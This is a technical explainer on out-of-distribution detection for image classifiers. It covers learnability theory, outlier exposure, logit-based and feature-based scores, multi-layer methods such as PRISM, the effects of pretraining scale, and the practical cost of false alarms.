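Detection can be impossible to learn even if the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed that restriction in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. A useful detector has to accept some ID pictures that differ from its training pictures. But a finite training set is compatible with many ID distributions, and an input that is ID under one may be OOD under another.

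A gap between the ID and OOD distributions makes detection learnable. Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every ID input. A detector that accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an OOD input, and as the training set grows, it accepts almost every new ID input. Fang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the nearest-neighbour score approaches the best achievable error under this condition, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are learnable.

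Garov and Chaudhuri show that a gap isn't always necessary. If the two distributions don't overlap, it is enough for the density of either one to be smooth to a known degree. They also find that, with a gap or a smooth density, a developer can know in advance how many examples will suffice if the ID inputs lie in a region of known maximum size.

The number can be enormous, however. Dividing a cube into cells a tenth as wide produces 10 cells in one dimension, 1,000 in three, and 10^3072 for the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture. A detector may need far fewer examples for real pictures, because they occupy a tiny part of that cube, but the theorem gives no figure for that case.

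Fang and colleagues also present their results as theoretical support for MSP, ODIN and energy. Their proofs let an algorithm choose any weights for the network. A post-hoc score has to use weights already trained for classification, so the results don't guarantee that the score will work on an ordinary classifier. The gap must also exist in the space where the score measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart as pixels but have nearly the same features.

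### What training with outliers estimates

Developers can supply some of the missing information by showing the network outliers during training. In Outlier Exposure, a widely used method of this kind, the network learns to give outliers the same probability for every known class. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives the largest softmax probability that an ideally trained network would then produce:

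MSP(x) = 1/K + q(x) · (m(x) − 1/K)

Here q is the probability that the input came from the training distribution rather than the outliers, and m is the probability of the most likely known class, given that the input is ID.

The product combines two kinds of uncertainty. With ten classes, an ambiguous picture that is almost certainly ID (q = 0.99, m = 0.5) scores 0.50. A picture that clearly fits one class but is far more likely to be an outlier (q = 0.6, m = 1) scores 0.64, so it looks more familiar. A network with an extra class for outliers avoids this, because one minus the probability of that class equals q.

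The optimal score for the outliers the developers chose may be worse for others. Including m, which doesn't depend on the outliers, makes the score less dependent on that choice. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* found in its experiments that the different methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

The choice of outliers mattered greatly in a small test by Li and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

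Outlier training can also make a classifier less robust. When Li and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy on altered images of known classes, such as corrupted pictures, fell by more than 10%. If the network has to handle noisy images, this loss may outweigh the improved detection.

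### Uncertain labels and unusual features

Post-hoc scores are not trained on outliers, and Li and colleagues argue that they therefore measure the wrong quantity. Logits indicate how uncertain the label is, and distances between features indicate how unusual the network's representation is, but neither directly indicates whether the input came from a different distribution.

They argue that a network trained to sort cars from trucks needs features that differ between the two, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog activates the truck features, its features may resemble those of a truck and its logits may be just as confident. Because the logits are computed from the features, any score based on either or both will be the same for the dog and the truck if their features coincide.

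Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the two main feature directions, the dogs almost entirely overlap the cats. In a similar test, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

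The choice of classes makes these tests especially hard. Cats were the only animals in the first training set, so the classifier could recognise them by any feature that animals share. The result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often in a network with a thousand classes. A two-dimensional plot and one distance score also can't establish that the full feature vectors of cats and dogs are indistinguishable.

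Pictures of known classes can also have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several known classes, much like input D in the toy network, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. On average, networks were clearly less certain about these pictures than about other ID pictures. Logit-based scores separated these pictures from *ImageNet-OOD*, the hand-checked set of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

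Rejecting one of these pictures is a false alarm in OOD detection, though it may be useful to someone who wants to catch wrong labels.

Classifiers often had the opposite problem of labelling unfamiliar pictures confidently. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. On pictures of striped textures, the logit-based scores were close to chance.

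The results behind these averages vary widely between models. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model, a transformer pretrained without labels on images from the internet. A high average shows that the scores often fail, but not that the network lacks the information needed for detection.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With pairs of sentences based on image captions as OOD inputs, the FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than accepting 95% of inputs at random. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift. If BART labels them correctly, its users may want them to be accepted.

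### When more data reduces the uncertainty

Some researchers try to solve the problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the network's weights. They might train several networks and see where their predictions disagree, or estimate a probability distribution over the weights. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs don't become less common.

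One test used a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with a Gaussian approximation to the distribution over the linear classifier's weights. With more training data, that distribution narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, until it was nearly as bad as with a single set of weights.

More data removes the uncertainty only along directions in which the training features vary. If the third feature of the toy network were always exactly zero in training, no amount of data would determine its weight, and input B would still produce uncertain logits. The objection is therefore strongest for unknown inputs whose features resemble those of known classes.

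### A direct test of combining logits and features

Hybrid scores combine logits and features on the assumption that each misses different OOD inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with Hybrid-Add, which normalises MSP and the Mahalanobis score and adds them. Hybrid-Add did better than either score alone on textures for some models, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the separate scores either.

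The results contradict any claim that logits and features always complement each other, but they don't show that MSP and the Mahalanobis distance detect the same pictures. A sum of two scores can do worse than the better score alone if the other score doesn't respond to the OOD inputs, as the calculation by Magesh and colleagues showed. This can happen even when each score detects some pictures that the other misses.

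Hybrid-Add also used the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which does badly on many networks unless the features are first scaled to equal length. CORE's sum uses a different feature-based score and had a higher AUROC than either of its parts on all five networks tested. A stronger test of Li and colleagues' conclusion would record which pictures each score catches at the same false-alarm rate and try more than one rule for combining the scores.

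### How much error is irreducible?

For feature-based scores, Li and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by missing information from errors caused by using the available information badly. They compared three detectors on the last-layer features of four ImageNet networks:

1. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, with AUROC A₁.
2. The Mahalanobis distance after PCA on both ID and OOD features. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC, A₂.
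3. A linear classifier trained with labelled ID and OOD features and tested on held-out ones, with AUROC A₃. They call this the oracle.

The total error of the Mahalanobis distance then splits into three parts:

1 − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (1 − A₃)

Li and colleagues attribute the first part to irrelevant features and the last, which they call irreducible, to features that don't distinguish ID from OOD inputs.

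Using OOD data to choose the directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. On the two vision transformers, it removed nearly all of the difference between the distance's error and the oracle's. The encoder had therefore learned useful information that the ordinary distance obscured. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which estimate the important directions from ID data alone, recovered little or none of this gain on the transformers.

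However, the choice of directions didn't carry over to other OOD data. For the smaller transformer, 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it clearly worse on textures and iNaturalist. The 10-point gain therefore requires having examples of the incoming OOD inputs in advance.

The name "irreducible error" is too strong, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear score can do better. Suppose a single feature lies between −1 and 1 for ID inputs, and between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3, equally often, for OOD inputs. Any linear score ranks half of the OOD inputs above all the ID inputs and half below, so the AUROC is 50% and the irreducible error, 1 − A₃, is 50 percentage points. Yet the distance from zero, a simple nonlinear score, separates the two groups perfectly.

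The highest AUROC that any last-layer score can reach comes from ranking inputs by the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density of their features. A linear classifier can at best match that ranking, so its error may be higher than the true minimum. In Li and colleagues' scaling experiments on ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle beat all six ordinary scores they tried. It is a useful reference point there, but it doesn't rule out a better last-layer score, and it doesn't limit scores that use earlier layers.

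### What the earlier layers still contain

A network can discard information between its early layers and its last one, so an OOD input may stand out early on and look ordinary by the end. Lee and colleagues used several layers in 2018, but they needed OOD or adversarial examples to decide how much weight each layer should get. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, propose a method, PRISM, that uses only ID data:

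1. Take the outputs of several layers spread evenly through the network. Average each over the positions in the image and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Join these vectors into one long vector.
3. Use PCA on the training data to find the 512 directions with the most variance.
4. Within those directions, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Outside them, compute the squared length of the remainder.
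5. Multiply the two numbers and put a minus sign in front.

The table shows AUROCs in percent, averaged over the OOD sets for each collection of known classes. Wheat is one of the tasks from *ICONIC-444*, in which the industrial camera and background stay the same.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.6 | 77.9 | 64.2 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
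| Mahalanobis++, last hidden layer | 80.5 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 98.8 |
| Gram, several layers | 85.0 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 36.5 | 98.7 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, tuned on OOD data | 78.2 | 54.4 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| PRISM, several layers | 86.6 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 99.6 |

On surgical video, PRISM's AUROC is almost 21 points higher than that of Mahalanobis++, so scores from the last hidden layer missed much of what the network could detect. On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues did most of their tests, the difference is less than 0.1 points. But PRISM has a lower FPR95 there, averaging 35.8% over three networks, compared with 45.0% for Mahalanobis++.

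The medical results may reflect detection of changes in appearance more than detection of new classes. One of the OOD sets for the surgical videos, Cholec80, is another collection of surgical videos. Early layers respond strongly to colour and texture, so they may detect a different camera or hospital. Detecting such changes can be valuable, but it is a different task from recognising an unknown class, such as telling a dog from a cat after training only on cats.

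The best layers also depended on the OOD data. When Krumpl and colleagues tuned a weighted sum of layer scores, early layers got the most weight for tissue slides, intermediate layers for surgical video and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. This matches what Li and colleagues found when they chose directions within one layer. PRISM does worse than the tuned method on medical images, but it doesn't collapse on ImageNet as that method does.

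PRISM also combines two feature-based signals, and Krumpl and colleagues tested them separately. These are the FPR95 values in percent, averaged over OOD sets and, for ImageNet and the industrial images, over three networks:

| Part of the score | ImageNet | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance within the main directions | 38.6 | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| Remainder outside them | 58.2 | 17.2 | 20.3 |
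| Product of the two | 35.8 | 21.1 | 14.0 |

On ImageNet and the industrial images, the product accepts fewer OOD inputs than either part alone at the same false-alarm rate. The two parts therefore complement each other on average in these cases, although neither uses the logits. On medical images, the remainder alone works better than the product.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

If a classifier fails because its training task was too narrow, a broader task should help. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes, up to the largest DINOv2 model. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved only slowly with larger models and more varied data. Even for the largest model, the linear oracle had an AUROC below 95%.

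A detector with an AUROC of 95% may still make many errors in use. If the oracle's scores followed two Gaussians with equal spread, its FPR95 would be about 25%. The ordinary scores did worse than the oracle, and choosing the feature directions with OOD data closed much of the gap. So even the largest model had learned distinctions that its users couldn't fully exploit without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

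In a wider comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. On ImageNet-OOD, detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the OOD pictures came from, but their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

Those models had probably seen the supposedly unknown classes, but the result still shows why broad pretraining can work. The encoder may have learned to distinguish a class that is missing from the head's list. For example, an encoder that has learned to tell dogs from cats may keep that distinction when a developer later trains a head for airplanes, cats and trucks. Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining on many classes, though not as a complete solution.

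### The value of a detector without a guarantee

Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. That conclusion concerns the worst case, so a detector may still work well on the inputs a particular classifier receives. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs.

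Whether an imperfect detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a person checks every input that the detector rejects. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that means checking 495 ID inputs in addition to the OOD inputs caught:

| Detector | OOD inputs caught | Inputs checked | Checks per OOD input caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 of 35.8%, PRISM's average on ImageNet | 64 | 559 | 9 |
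| FPR95 of 66.5%, MSP's average in the tests by Li and colleagues | 34 | 529 | 16 |
| FPR95 of 95%, no better than chance | 5 | 500 | 100 |

With the first detector, checking is worthwhile if missing an OOD input is more than about nine times as bad as doing one check. The last detector finds no more OOD inputs than checking 500 inputs at random would. The same detector could be in the first row for one kind of OOD input and the last row for another. ID data can be used to set the false-alarm rate, but not to tell which row will apply to future inputs.
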